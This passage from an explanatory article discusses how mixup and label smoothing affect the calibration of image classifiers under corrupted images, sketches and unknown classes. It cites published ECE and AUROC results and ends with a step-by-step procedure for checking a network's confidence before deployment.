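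One remedy for smoothed networks is to subtract the mean from the logits, divide them by their p-norm, (Σₖ|zₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and rank answers by the largest result instead of by confidence. The user chooses p on held-out pictures. In smoothed networks, wrong answers tend to have a larger top logit than right answers with the same confidence, so dividing by the norm moves them down the ranking. The method recovered most of the lost performance in these networks but hardly affected networks trained on one-hot labels, in which the top logit carries no such extra information. The scores are not probabilities, so anyone who needs to weigh the consequences of a decision still has to calibrate the confidences separately. Trying the method on a mixup network requires no retraining.

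### When the pictures change

The images a classifier sees in use may be blurred, badly lit or taken with a different camera. An under-confident network's accuracy can then fall somewhat before the network becomes over-confident, as with the under-confident released models.

Wen and colleagues tested their ensembles on 75 corrupted versions of each CIFAR test set, covering 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. These are the average ECEs, including those for CAMixup, their variant that mixes only the classes on which the network is over-confident:

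| Ensemble | Corrupted pictures | No mixup | Mixup | CAMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-10 | 12.9% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-100 | 19.1% | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 9.8% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-100 | 13.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

Mixup raised the ECE in all four cases on clean images but lowered it in all four on corrupted ones, where it was still a substantial 8% to 9%. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that models move toward over-confidence as corruption gets worse, so a push toward under-confidence does no harm on corrupted images.

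CAMixup removed much of mixup's under-confidence on clean pictures, but its ECE on corrupted pictures was about the same as ordinary mixup's in three cases and far lower in the fourth. Much of mixup's benefit under corruption must therefore come from something other than low confidence on clean pictures, which weakens the case for accepting that under-confidence. Higher accuracy is one possible source of the benefit. Mixup raised the deep ensemble's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 76.8% to 83.3%, and CAMixup kept nearly all of that gain.

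### How a correction can remove a useful margin

A correction made after training is riskier because it raises confidence on every kind of picture. In the invented network, the temperature of 0.42 turns a raw confidence of 0.65 into 0.81. The network classifies 82% of clean pictures at that confidence correctly, so the correction is almost exact. But if it classifies only 70% of blurred pictures with a raw confidence of 0.65 correctly, the correction turns an underestimate of 0.05 into an overestimate of 0.11.

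Results from Carratino and colleagues fit this account. At α = 0.5, their correction for mixup had more than halved the ECE on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They also applied it to the same networks on ImageNet-V2, on corrupted pictures (ImageNet-C) and on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong:

| Test set | ECE at α = 0.25 | Corrected | ECE at α = 0.5 | Corrected |
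|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.034 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.072 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.065 | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.363 | 0.432 | 0.316 | 0.432 |

The correction raised the ECE in all six comparisons. It also did worse than ordinary mixup overall on corrupted CIFAR images, and the gap grew as the corruption became more severe.

Carratino and colleagues don't report whether the networks were over-confident or under-confident on these pictures. For ImageNet-A, at least 29 of the 31.6 points of ECE before the correction came from over-confidence, because under-confidence can contribute no more to the ECE than the accuracy, which was 2.3% at α = 0.5. On the other two sets, a lost margin is the likely explanation, but the correction's reduced contrast may also have done some harm, since accuracy on ImageNet-C fell by 0.4 points.

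The gradient penalty that Hu and colleagues added to mixup is a further example. At α = 0.2, where mixup was already fairly well calibrated, the penalty reduced the ECE on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pictures but raised it on corrupted ones, from 10.1% to 11.0% for CIFAR-10 and from 8.5% to 10.7% for CIFAR-100. At α = 1 it lowered the ECE on both clean and corrupted pictures, including from 12.6% to 7.5% on corrupted CIFAR-10. Weak mixing may have left only a small margin of under-confidence, which the classifier needed on corrupted pictures, while strong mixing left more than enough. These figures come from single training runs, so the small increases at α = 0.2 could be chance.

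The margin of under-confidence can also be far too large, even on corrupted pictures. At α = 1, NoisyMix, one of the methods Hu and colleagues tested, classified 91.5% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but had an ECE of 21.2%. Over-confidence can account for at most 8.5 points of that error, so at least 12 points were under-confidence.

Wen and colleagues added ordinary temperature scaling to CAMixup and found that it improved calibration on clean test pictures but not on corrupted ones. A temperature fitted on clean pictures doesn't reflect how confidence and accuracy will change when the pictures change.

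### Low confidence does not protect a ranking

The margin helps only a user who reads confidence as a probability. It gives no protection to someone who accepts the most confident answers, as an experiment by Xia and colleagues demonstrates. They combined 40,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident tenth of the answers:

| Label smoothing ε | Sketches accepted | Error rate on those sketches | Error rate on accepted photographs |
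|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 3.8% |

Smoothing lowered confidence on familiar photographs more than on sketches, so more sketches reached the top of the ranking. Accepted mistakes rose from 168 without smoothing to 905 at ε = 0.3. Whether mixup has the same effect is unknown, so a user who relies on a ranking shouldn't count a mixup network's low confidence as a safety margin.

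### Pictures of unknown classes

Some images that the network receives in use will belong to none of its classes. Every answer it gives for these images is wrong, so any confidence is too high. If the network is under-confident, a threshold of 0.9 will reject most of them, but it will also reject most images that do belong to its classes. AUROC is again the fairer test. Here it measures the probability that an image from one of the network's classes gets higher confidence than an image from outside them.

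Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and tested it on ImageNet classes it had never seen and on random noise:

| Method | AUROC, unknown classes | AUROC, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.9% | 70.6% |

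Mixup helped a great deal with noise but only a little with images of real objects, which are the more likely problem in use. Temperature scaling did surprisingly badly. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute this to lower confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but lowering both equally wouldn't change how the images rank by confidence. Temperature scaling can change that ranking when there are ten classes, but a fall of 24 points seems too large for that alone to explain.

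In another test, more and more noise was added to STL-10 pictures. The mixup network's confidence declined gradually, much as its accuracy did. The standard network's confidence fell at first, then rose again as the pictures became unrecognizable, so no confidence threshold would reliably filter them out.

In Yun and colleagues' CutMix experiments, by contrast, the network trained with mixup was no better than guessing at detecting foreign images. This may be because they used stronger mixing. Mixing lowers confidence on both familiar and foreign images, so strong mixing could make the two ranges of confidence overlap. Varying α on one pair of datasets would test this explanation.

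A method that detects unknown classes well may still be poor at detecting ordinary mistakes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that popular methods for detecting unknown classes generally made it harder to separate a network's right answers from its wrong ones. A user who faces both problems needs to test for each.

### Checking a network before use

Since mixup's effect varies with the network, the data and the mixing strength, the practical course is to measure it. The following procedure needs only labeled pictures and a trained network:

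1. Collect pictures from the setting where the network will work, and label them. Leave them unmixed, because confidence on blends is a poor guide to confidence on photographs. Keep them out of training, and divide them at random into a fitting set and a test set, with all near-duplicates on the same side.
2. Run the complete system on the fitting set. If the system averages several networks, use the averaged probabilities.
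3. Plot the reliability diagram with the number of pictures in each group, and compute accuracy minus mean confidence, to see whether the network is under-confident by more than sampling noise would explain.
4. Fit one temperature on the fitting set. If the task only requires accepting or rejecting answers, choose a threshold there as well.
5. Plot the diagram again on the test set, both with and without the correction, and count the accepted answers and the mistakes among them.
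6. Repeat the last step for each condition that matters, such as each camera or night-time pictures, and for some pictures of unknown classes.

The second set of pictures is necessary because a threshold chosen for its low error rate on one set will usually have a somewhat higher error rate on another. Checking that the error rate meets a strict standard also takes a lot of data. If a user accepts 100 answers and all of them are right, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% level of certainty. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 accepted answers without a mistake.

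The last step may show that the correction improves calibration on clear pictures but worsens it on blurred ones. If the system can detect which kind a picture is, for example from the camera's settings, it can use a separate temperature for each. Otherwise the user has to choose one of the two temperatures, based on how often each kind of picture occurs and how serious a mistake on it would be.
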